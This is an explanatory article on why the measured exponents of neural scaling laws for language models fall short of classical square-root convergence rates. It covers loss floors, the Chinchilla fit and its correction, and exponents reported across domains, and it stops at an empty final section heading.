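# Why neural scaling laws converge more slowly than the square-root rate, and what that means for returns to data and compute

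## What do a scaling law and a convergence rate measure?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, usually the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the error of each, and fit a curve to the results. For language models the curve is usually a power law, in which every doubling of a resource removes the same fraction of the error that more of that resource could still remove. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found such trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

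A convergence rate is the older, theoretical counterpart of a scaling law. Statisticians and optimisation theorists prove how fast a learning procedure's error shrinks as it receives more samples or takes more steps. In the best-known results, error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples or steps, which is faster than neural networks improve.

Developers use scaling laws mainly for planning. They fit a curve to cheap training runs and extrapolate to an expensive one. The laws have recently entered policy debates too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*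 (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

### Loss, and the part of it that training can remove

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, the stage that scaling laws usually describe, developers train the model on a huge body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. They measure progress by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats.

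Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss on the next token is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats, if it continues with "that".

Now suppose that these four words follow the phrase with exactly those frequencies across all the text in the world. The model's probabilities are then perfect, but its average loss is still 1.21 nats because nobody can know which of the four words a given writer will choose. A cruder model that gave each word a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Training could reduce that loss by 0.17 nats, to the minimum possible average of 1.21.

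Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called these two parts the reducible and the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the split as an exact identity: the expected cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss by fitting a curve and finding the level at which it would flatten. Treating that level as the entropy of the text assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that a transformer (the standard design for language models) of unlimited size and training could reproduce the distribution exactly. They also reported that even the largest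 language models of 2020 did not yield a meaningful estimate for language.

### Parameters, tokens, steps and compute

Four quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens. T is the number of training steps, each of which processes a batch of tokens and then updates the parameters once. C is the training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications).

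For a single pass over the data, C is about 6ND. For each token, the forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it. Their best-known model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, according to Kaplan.

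If the model sees each token only once and every batch holds the same number of tokens b, then the number of tokens seen after T steps is D = b × T. A loss that falls as a power of D therefore falls as the same power of T, and only the constant in front changes. Some classical results are in terms of samples and others are in terms of steps, so the exponent measured in such a run can be compared with both.

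Either condition can fail. By default, Kaplan and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 524,288 tokens. That is about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of about 23 billion, so those runs went over the same text more than five times, and the number of steps no longer measured the amount of fresh data. Batch size also varies in practice. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that developers use larger batches for longer runs, though less than proportionally, and adjust the learning rate (the size of each update) along with them. The number of tokens can then grow somewhat faster than effective training time, which would make the exponent slightly smaller when measured per token than per unit of training time.

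### The three-term formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and summarised their losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model, because even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters cannot represent the true distribution of text. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because the model has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

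The exponents α and β determine how steeply each penalty falls, while the coefficients A and B multiply it by a constant factor at every scale. A better training method that halved B would halve the data penalty at every dataset size, whereas a higher β would reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of tokens.

The formula also explains why training curves often flatten well above E. If a developer keeps N fixed and adds data without limit, the loss settles at E + A/N^α. Any level at which a curve flattens is a floor, and the irreducible loss E is the lowest one. Training noise can also produce a floor. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes the textbook case, in which the update size never shrinks and random variation between batches leaves a residual error proportional to the update size.

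Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the three-term form often fits markedly worse than other methods, and they note that it lacks theoretical support. They prefer to fit separate curves for loss against N at each fixed D and for loss against D at each fixed N, with constants that may differ from curve to curve. They grant that the three-term formula is easy to interpret and useful for finding the best split of a compute budget. The formula is best treated as a convenient summary of loss over the range where it was fitted.

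### Why the floor matters for reading a slope

Researchers usually plot scaling laws with logarithmic scales on both axes. Take a loss that depends on data alone, L = E + B/D^β. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log B − β log D

which is a straight line with slope −β. Without the subtraction there is no straight line, because the logarithm of a sum does not split up in this way. The curve bends and flattens as the constant E takes over.

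The distortion can be large. Suppose the floor is 2 nats and the reducible loss is 1 nat, falling with an exponent of 1/2. With a hundred times the data, the reducible loss drops to 0.1, so the total goes from 3 to 2.1. Fitting a power law to those two totals gives an exponent of about 0.08. After another hundredfold increase the total is 2.01, and the same method gives about 0.01, although the true exponent is still 1/2. A slope measured on the total loss is an apparent exponent, and with a positive floor it is always too small. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that an error in the estimated floor also carries over into the exponent.

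### Convergence rates, and what an exponent costs

A convergence rate describes how quickly excess risk shrinks as training data grows. Excess risk is the gap between a trained model's expected loss and that of the best model in some comparison class. If the class is all transformers with N parameters, the penalty for finite size cancels because the best model in the class has it too. This leaves the data term B/D^β, so β is the exponent to compare with the classical rates for learning from samples.

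Learning curves can have quite different shapes depending on which resource is growing, so we need to say which one we mean. Novikov separates error as a function of samples, of iterations and of overall resources, and notes that all three are called "learning curves". On a fixed sample, and with a suitably well-behaved loss function, the gap to the best fit on that sample can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. The error on new cases may fall only as a power of the sample size.

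A convergence rate is usually a theorem, often a bound, and it holds wherever its assumptions hold. A scaling law is a pattern observed over a certain range with a certain architecture, dataset and training recipe, and it may not hold under other conditions.

The exponent determines how much more of a resource is needed to reduce the reducible loss by a given factor. If this loss is proportional to 1/x^p for some resource x, halving it requires x^p to double, so x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/p).

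| Exponent | Reducible loss removed by doubling the resource | Resource needed to halve the reducible loss | Resource needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1/2 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1/3 | 21% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Small differences between exponents therefore produce large differences in the resources needed, and the gap widens with the size of the improvement. The rule applies only to the part of the loss that the resource controls. Extra tokens shrink the data term but not the model-size term. When α and β are both 1/2, halving the whole reducible loss takes four times the parameters and four times the tokens, and therefore sixteen times the compute. The exponent for compute, κ, is then only 1/4, even with the best split between model size and data.

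### The puzzle

In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues compared their fitted exponents with theory. They expected 1/2 for the model-size term, based on a result about two-layer networks, and took 1/2 for the data term as the fastest rate that step-by-step training on random samples could attain. The fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. They noted that the data exponent was bound to fall somewhat short of 1/2 but was far below it. They wrote that "future models and training approaches should endeavor to increase these coefficients," meaning the exponents. At 0.28, halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens, compared with four times at the square-root rate.

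The gap was known before 2022. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) compared theoretical exponents of 1/2 and 1 with measured values between 0.07 and 0.35 in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found no theory that explained the difference. In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of a modern language model, and they proposed one for the case where data is the bottleneck.

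A developer can estimate the cost of the next training run from the measured exponents and coefficients without knowing why the exponents are low. The cause matters for whether anyone can raise the exponents, as Hoffmann and colleagues asked. A better training method might raise them if the slowness comes from how developers train networks, but if it comes from the structure of text, a new method alone may only lower the coefficients.

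## Why would one expect error to fall as one over the square root of the data?

The square-root rate comes from averaging. If you toss a coin n times, the share of heads estimates its chance of landing heads. Chance deviations partly cancel, so the number of heads typically differs from its expected value in proportion to √n, and dividing by n leaves an error proportional to 1/√n. For a fair coin, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Hestness and colleagues proved the rate for the average absolute error, which for a fair coin is about 1/√(2πn).

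Researchers judge language models by log loss, though. Someone who believes that a fair coin has a 0.55 chance of heads has an average log loss 0.005 nats per toss higher than someone who knows the true probability. With a belief of 0.505, the excess is only 0.00005 nats. Making the error ten times smaller makes the excess a hundred times smaller, because log loss is flat at its minimum and rises with the square of the error. The squared error averages about 1/n, so the excess log loss also falls as 1/n.

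For an experiment with k possible outcomes, such as a die with k faces, Barkeshli and colleagues derive the expected excess log loss of counting as

(k − 1) / (2n)

plus terms that shrink faster. The numerator is k − 1 because the last probability follows from the others. After 1,000 rolls of a six-sided die, the excess is about 0.0025 nats. The formula holds once every outcome has turned up many times. Before that, an outcome that has never appeared gets an estimated probability of zero, and its first appearance would cost an infinite loss, so in practice one adds a small amount to every count.

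The same estimate from the same tosses therefore has an exponent of 1/2 by absolute error and 1 by squared error or log loss, so the "classical" rate depends on the error measure. For cross-entropy, the simplest classical expectation is 1/n, and neural networks look even slower against that than against the square-root rate.

### Models with many parameters

The 1/n rate carries over to much larger problems. In one of their experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences by random walks on a network of 8,192 points and 53,292 links, with each step going to a randomly chosen neighbour. A learner that counts how often each point follows each other point has an expected excess loss of about 49,000/D nats after D steps. It needs about 4.9 million steps to come within 0.01 nats of perfect prediction, and ten times as many to come within 0.001. (Transformers learned this table more slowly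 than counting does, with an exponent of about 0.75.)

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews a general version of the result, due to Amari and Murata. If a model has d adjustable parameters and the learner chooses the values that make the data most probable, the excess log loss is about d/(2n) for large n. The result also covers models in which no setting of the parameters is exactly right, but d is then an effective number of parameters, and the excess is the gap to the best model available.

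For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, naively applying d/(2n) gives 0.025 nats. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit is about 0.16 nats at that scale, more than six times as large. Doubling the tokens would halve the d/(2n) estimate but reduce the fitted term by only 18%. The comparison is rough because the d/(2n) rule assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting parameters and that the data determine them uniquely. One pass of training does not reach the best fit, and many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function.

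### Choosing among models in the worst case

The square-root rate returns when a learner must choose among models on noisy evidence. Suppose it has M candidate classifiers and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on n random examples. Each candidate's measured error rate differs from its true rate by roughly 1/√n, as with the coin, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. A uniform-convergence bound limits the largest such discrepancy across the whole set. With probability at least 1 − δ, no measured rate is off by more than

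√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

and the chosen classifier is at most twice that much worse than the best one.

If one candidate never makes a mistake, the learner can do better, because it can discard any other candidate after a single error. A candidate with a true error rate above ε makes no errors on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate has a true error rate of at most ln(M/δ)/n. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the guarantee is about 0.2 percentage points if a perfect candidate exists and about 6 points without that assumption.

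Hestness and colleagues noted that such bounds usually assume either that the model fits the data correctly or that the amount of data far exceeds the model's capacity, and that these assumptions are often too strict for real applications. The resulting guarantees tend to be loose or even empty.

Error in language modelling need not follow the 1/√n bound, even though nobody can predict text perfectly. The bound has to cover the worst problem for each sample size, and the worst problem can change as n grows. Suppose a learner must choose between always guessing heads and always guessing tails. If the coin's bias towards heads is about 1/√n, then n tosses cannot reliably reveal it, and a wrong choice raises the error rate by an amount of order 1/√n. If the bias is fixed, the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of tosses. A learning curve describes one fixed problem,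 so it can fall much faster than the bound, as Viering and Loog point out.

Recent theory classifies how error can fall with more data when the problem stays fixed. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) studies the rule of picking the candidate with the fewest training mistakes, without assuming that any candidate is perfect. Depending on the set of candidates, error falls exponentially, eventually falls faster than 1/√n, or falls arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) defines arbitrarily slow learning, for learners in general, as the case where no rate that shrinks to zero, however slowly, holds for every data distribution.

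Even a single method can have very different learning curves on different problems. Viering and Loog describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. When two equally common classes lie far apart, it mislabels a case only if every training example came from the other class, so its error rate with n training examples is 2^(−n). In a simple problem with overlapping classes, its error rate approaches 1/3, and the excess over 1/3 falls roughly as 1/n².

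### What gradient descent guarantees

Neural networks do not learn by counting or by comparing a list of candidates. They train by stochastic gradient descent or one of its relatives. At each step the method uses a random sample of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the other way. The best-known guarantee for this procedure is also a square-root rate, and it rests on three assumptions:

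- The loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface.
- The gradient estimates are right on average, and their mean squared length is at most G².
- The best parameters lie within a distance R of the starting point.

Under these conditions, Bubeck's survey *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that the average of the parameter settings visited in T steps has an expected excess loss of at most RG/√T.

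The proof follows the squared distance between the current parameters and the best ones. With a step size of η, each step reduces that squared distance, on average, by at least 2η times the current excess loss, because on a convex surface moving against the gradient brings the parameters closer to the solution. The same step can also add up to η²G², since it has a finite length and a partly random direction. The squared distance starts at no more than R² and can never become negative. Adding up all T steps and dividing by 2ηT gives

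average excess loss ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term is large when the steps are very small, because the parameters barely move, and the second is large when the steps are large, because noise keeps pushing the parameters off course. Setting η to R/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is RG/√T. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, although R and G may themselves depend on it.

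No gradient method can guarantee a better rate for all such problems. Bubeck presents a lower bound that Nemirovski and Yudin published in 1983. For any T up to the number of parameters, there is a convex problem on which the excess loss is still at least RG/(2(1 + √T)) after T steps, even with exact gradients. In that problem, each gradient reveals only one new coordinate, so the method always lacks a coordinate it needs. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) establishes matching limits for noisy gradients, with which reaching an excess loss of ε takes on the order of R²G²/ε² steps in the worst case.

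The guarantee improves to 2G²/(μ(T + 1)) if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. For example, the coin's log loss has a curvature of at least 4 at its minimum, which is why its excess loss falls as 1/n. But when the curvature is slight, the faster rate takes many steps to help. With R and G both equal to 1 and μ equal to 0.001, the 1/T bound drops below the square-root bound only after about four million steps. Bubeck notes that in machine learning the curvature can be as small as one over the sample size. In a single pass with one example per step, the 1/T bound would then be useless because it would never fall much below 2G².

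Smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes only gradually, raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1 when gradients are exact, and a refinement by Nesterov raises it to 2. When gradients are noisy, smoothness brings no improvement in general. Bubeck mentions exceptions for squared error and for logistic loss, which is the two-outcome version of a language model's cross-entropy.

In a single pass over the data, each example gives a gradient that is correct on average for the loss on all possible data, so the guarantee covers new cases as well as the training set. After the first pass, the guarantee may no longer cover new cases. If examples are grouped into batches, error on smooth problems still falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as the batch size grows no faster than the square root of that number.

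### The argument in the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann and colleagues took the benchmark for each reducible term of their formula from a different branch of theory.

For the data term, they reasoned that a single pass over the data amounts to stopping a stochastic gradient method early, so the excess loss should shrink at that method's convergence rate. They described this rate as "lower-bounded" by 1/D^(1/2), citing a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro, and as independent of the number of parameters, citing Bubeck. A lower bound on the loss sets an upper limit of 1/2 on the exponent β, so a value somewhat below 1/2 would not have surprised them.

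Bubeck credits Robbins and Monro with the insight that gradient methods still work when the gradients are only right on average. The lower bound comes from Nemirovski and Yudin, and it applies to the hardest problem in a class. So 1/2 is the best exponent that a method can guarantee for every convex problem of this kind, but an easier problem can have a higher one, as the coin shows.

For the model-size term, Hoffmann and colleagues relied on *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Siegel and Xu, 2019), which studies how closely a two-layer network can match a target function as its number of hidden neurons grows. Barron's theorem, the classic result of this type, gives an error of at most C/√H for a network with H hidden neurons, where C depends on the target (*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, 2026). The square root again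 comes from averaging. A suitable target is an average over a very large collection of neurons, and a random sample of H of them reproduces that average to within about 1/√H.

The theorem covers only functions whose high-frequency components are weak enough, a class known as Barron space. For other functions, the exponent can shrink as the number of input variables grows. Even within this theory, Siegel and Xu proved only a slower rate in one of their theorems and conjectured that it could be improved to 1/√H, as *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. Hoffmann and colleagues gave no reason why a transformer predicting text should behave like a two-layer network.

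Barron's bound also uses a different measure of error from log loss, namely the root-mean-square distance between two functions. If log loss rises with the square of that error, as it does near the optimum for the coin, the same theorem suggests a loss term that falls as 1/H. In a two-layer network with a fixed number of inputs, the number of parameters is proportional to H, so the expected exponent would be 1 rather than 1/2. The benchmark for α is therefore even less secure than the one for β.

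### Transformers are not convex

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function and loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, it would be no higher at the point halfway between the original and swapped parameters. But at that point the two neurons have identical incoming weights, so they act as one and the network usually does worse. Without convexity, moving against the gradient need not bring the parameters closer to the best solution, so the first step of the proof fails.

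Convex theory describes training surprisingly well in practice. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites several studies in which the theory closely matched the loss curves of deep networks, and uses it to recommend a peak learning rate proportional to 1/√T. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which develops a training method without a preset learning-rate schedule, rejects the non-convexity objection as misguided. After an initial period, the method's loss curves closely fit a/√(t + b) + c. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, early losses predicted later ones with high accuracy.

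This is good evidence that non-convexity alone does not rule out square-root behaviour within a training run. It is weaker evidence about the true exponent, because the floor c can take whatever value fits best. Hoffmann and colleagues' data term, for example, has an exponent of 0.28. Between 50 billion and 500 billion tokens, a square-root curve with a floor 0.13 nats higher matches it at both ends and differs from it by at most about 0.012 nats in between. The extra constant b would allow an even closer match. A square-root curve can therefore fit well over such a range even if the true exponent is much lower.

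### When better solutions lie further away

The guarantee also assumes that R is fixed. That fails if the loss keeps falling however far the parameters move from their starting point. Even then, the rate is sometimes still 1/√T apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, a model that should give some event a probability of 1 can approach it by scaling up its weights. The remaining loss shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so the distance needed to reduce it to ε grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε.

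The exponent changes if the distance grows as a power of 1/ε. The proof for gradient descent never used the fact that its target was the best solution, so it works for any target. Choose one whose excess loss is ε, and suppose that the nearest such target lies at a distance of ε^(−q). In units where G is 1, a suitable step size gives

excess loss ≤ ε + ε^(−q)/√T

The first term is what the target itself leaves unlearned, and the second is the cost of travelling to it. An ambitious target makes the first term small and the second large. Up to a constant factor, the best choice makes them equal:

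ε = ε^(−q)/√T, so ε^(1+q) = T^(−1/2), and ε = T^(−1/(2(1+q)))

When q = 0, the distance is fixed and the exponent is 1/2 as before, so halving the bound takes 4 times as many steps. The exponent drops to 1/4 for q = 1, which requires 16 times as many steps, and to 1/6 for q = 2, which requires 64 times as many.

A model with many independent features of decreasing importance can have q = 1. Suppose that feature number i accounts for 1/i² of a squared-error loss, but its signal is so faint that the model needs a weight of √i to use it. Learning the first k features leaves an error of about 1/k, and the weight vector's distance from zero grows in proportion to k, so halving the error requires doubling that distance.

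This derivation is an illustration for convex problems and does not establish that transformers behave this way. It also gives only an upper bound on the loss, so actual training could be faster. For instance, plain gradient descent with exact gradients achieves an exponent of 1/3 on the feature example. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.28, which would require q to be about 0.79. Each halving of the excess loss would then require a solution about 1.7 times as far away.

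An exponent of 1/2 is thus a benchmark for a particular class of problems rather than a law of learning. A slower curve doesn't contradict these theorems. One of their assumptions may fail, or RG may be so large that the bound is far above the actual loss at every scale tried so far.

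## What exponents have been measured?

Published exponents range from about 0.05 to 0.8. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks and models, and some reflects how researchers measured error and fitted their curves.

### Four domains in 2017

Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, measured how error falls with data in four domains. In each domain, they trained models on random subsets of the training set, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds or thousands of times the size of the smallest. In most experiments they also searched for the best model size for each data size. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

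"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (Hestness et al., 2017) first measured German-to-English translation in a setup meant to approximate the conditions of the theory, which predicted an exponent of 1/2 for a model of fixed size. The models were LSTMs, a recurrent design that preceded the transformer, and error was the share of tokens they got wrong. Fitting a power law plus a constant gave exponents of 0.36 for a model with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. Taking the best model at each data size and fitting no constant gave a lower exponent of 0.128. The first two exponents describe how quickly a model approaches its own limit, while the third describes how quickly total error falls, including any part that no amount of data can remove.

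Language models had the lowest exponents, at 0.066 for models that predict words and 0.094 for models that predict characters. With an exponent of 0.066, doubling the data lowers the total loss by only about 4.5%. Two different recurrent designs gave almost the same exponent for words. For characters, a different optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% but barely changed the exponent.

In speech recognition, two systems trained on up to 11,940 hours of audio both had exponents of about 0.30, measured by the share of characters they got wrong.

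In the image experiments, the exponent depended heavily on how error was measured. The team trained networks on between 1 and 800 photographs for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. With fewer than about 25 photographs per class, the networks did little better than random guessing. With more, the exponent was 0.31 for how often the network's first guess was wrong, 0.35 for cross-entropy, and 0.49 for how often all of its first five guesses were wrong. The last figure is almost the square-root rate, although the paper's headline range stops at 0.35.

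### The first transformer laws

Kaplan and colleagues moved to transformers and much larger scales. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers). The training data was between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted the total cross-entropy loss as a pure power law, although they acknowledged that it must flatten eventually. The exponents were

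- 0.076 for model size, with ample data,
- 0.095 for data, with large models and training stopped before overfitting,
- 0.050 for compute, with the best split between model size and training.

The same paper contains an exponent well above 1/2. To describe how a given model improves during training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are constants and S is the number of training steps, adjusted to what the run would have needed with very large batches. The first term does not change during training, so it acts as a floor for each model size. The loss above that floor fell with an exponent of 0.76.

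That figure may be too high. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the earlier team used one learning-rate schedule for every run. Midway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would reach. These inflated early losses make the training curve look steeper than it should.

Later researchers have also revised the paper's advice on how to spend compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that model size grow much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both answers with the same two-layer transformers by leaving out or including the embedding parameters. Researchers still cite 0.076 and 0.095, but these are apparent exponents, measured on the total loss.

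### Chinchilla and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues included a loss floor in their fit and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The fit gave exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and a floor of 1.69 nats.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate that fit. They did not have the losses, so they recovered 245 runs from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the accuracy of the recovered losses to about 0.01 nats. They dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on very little data for their model size. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave exponents of 0.348 for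 model size and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02, and a loss floor of 1.82.

The difference came mainly from a mistake in the original fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the constants by minimising a penalty for the mismatch between predicted and observed losses. They averaged this penalty over the runs instead of adding it up, which made it hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this explanation. The same mistake produced confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

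Rounding added to the error, because the original data exponent was 0.2849 and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published formula implies that a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's scale needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods gave.

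The correction raises the data exponent to 0.366, considerably closer to 1/2. With this exponent, halving the data term takes between six and seven times as many tokens, instead of about twelve. For a model trained on as much data as Chinchilla, the estimated data term drops from about 0.16 nats to 0.075. But the corrected exponent is still several standard errors below 1/2, provided that the three-term formula is right.

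### One model size at a time

Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data using their preferred method, which fits a separate curve and floor for each model size instead of one joint formula. The data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. After they removed two outliers, the mean was 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.085. The separate curves had about a sixth of the joint formula's mean squared error, but they had many more adjustable constants, so some of the variation in the exponents between model sizes may be noise.

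They also trained their own small, two-layer transformers on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with at most 100 tokens of context. The data exponents ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, with a mean of 0.51, so these models learned real text at about the square-root rate. The mean exponent for model size was 0.35. It rose to about 0.5 in runs with a shorter context, smaller batches, and a different rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as models grow wider.

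This result does not apply directly to large language models. A two-layer network with a short context cannot use most of the structure in a long document, however much data it receives. The fitted floor of 2.80 nats is probably the limit of such networks rather than the entropy of the text. The experiment shows how quickly they approach that limit.

### Newer and larger sets of runs

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of web pages in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* and obtained much lower exponents. They trained over 280 models that used up to 2.7 billion parameters per token. For dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, the exponents were 0.18 for model size and 0.20 for data. The floor was 1.36 nats, less than half of what Barkeshli and colleagues found for their two-layer models. The measured exponent therefore depends on more than the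 text.

Most of Ludziejewski and colleagues' models were mixtures of experts, which are networks that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. With 32 experts, the data exponent rose to 0.27 and the model-size exponent fell to 0.16, where model size counts only the parameters that a token uses. Their formula required the exponents to change smoothly with the number of experts and gave all models the same floor.

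*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, by Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), reports the opposite change in the model-size exponent, based on 457 models trained on text and images together. The dense models had exponents of 0.30 for model size and 0.34 for data, while the mixtures of experts had exponents of 0.71 and 0.37 and a higher fitted floor. Because the two teams found changes in opposite directions, 0.71 is weak evidence that mixtures of experts improve faster than the square-root rate.

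Shukor and colleagues' dense models also show that one set of runs can yield very different exponents. A fit to the lowest total loss at each level of compute, without a floor, gave 0.049, almost the same as Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050. Both that figure and the exponents of 0.30 and 0.34 describe the runs correctly. They differ because only the fit that gave 0.30 and 0.34 has a floor, and because compute has to be divided between parameters and tokens.

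Researchers can estimate the exponents without estimating a floor. If reducible loss falls as 1/D^β, the rate at which loss changes with each extra token falls as 1/D^(β+1), and the constant floor drops out. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The log-log slope of this rate was about −1.3 for both model size and data, which implies exponents near 0.3. A weakness of the method is that it has to estimate rates of change from a limited number of noisy losses.

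Videau and colleagues also found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains, an interaction the three-term formula cannot represent. That formula's errors are largest for small models with a lot of data and large models with little, so the fitted exponents can depend on how many such runs a study includes. The team's alternative formula raises the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power. On three runs far larger than those used in the fit, its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the three-term formula. On a second set of large runs, with up to 25 billion parameters, the two formulas did about equally well.

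Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage, whereas standard models predict the next token. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models with up to 11 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. With a loss floor of 2.41, the exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.38.

Exponents were lower in experiments that repeated the same data many times. In a separate fit to such runs, Ni and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.13, but they omitted the loss floor because its fitted value was almost zero. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) kept a floor of 1.25 and used the lowest loss that repeated training reached on each amount of data. The loss above that floor fell with an exponent of 0.17. Both exponents measure how much a model can learn from a fixed stock of data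 over many passes, not how quickly it learns from fresh text.

### Particle collisions and cells

The widest contrast comes from scientific data. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the three-term formula to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The exponent was 0.225 for model size but only 0.059 for the number of jets. Halving the data term would therefore take more than 100,000 times as many jets. The fit included a floor, so a very low exponent does not always come from leaving one out.

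Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, found exponents above 1/2 for gene activity in individual cells. They converted each cell's measurements into eight tokens and trained transformers to predict them. The exponents were 0.81 for model size and 0.57 for the number of cells. The fitted formula predicted four additional runs to within 0.5%. However, it has five adjustable constants and was fitted to only 22 combinations of model size and data, and the amount of data varied less than tenfold.

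### How firm the fitted values are

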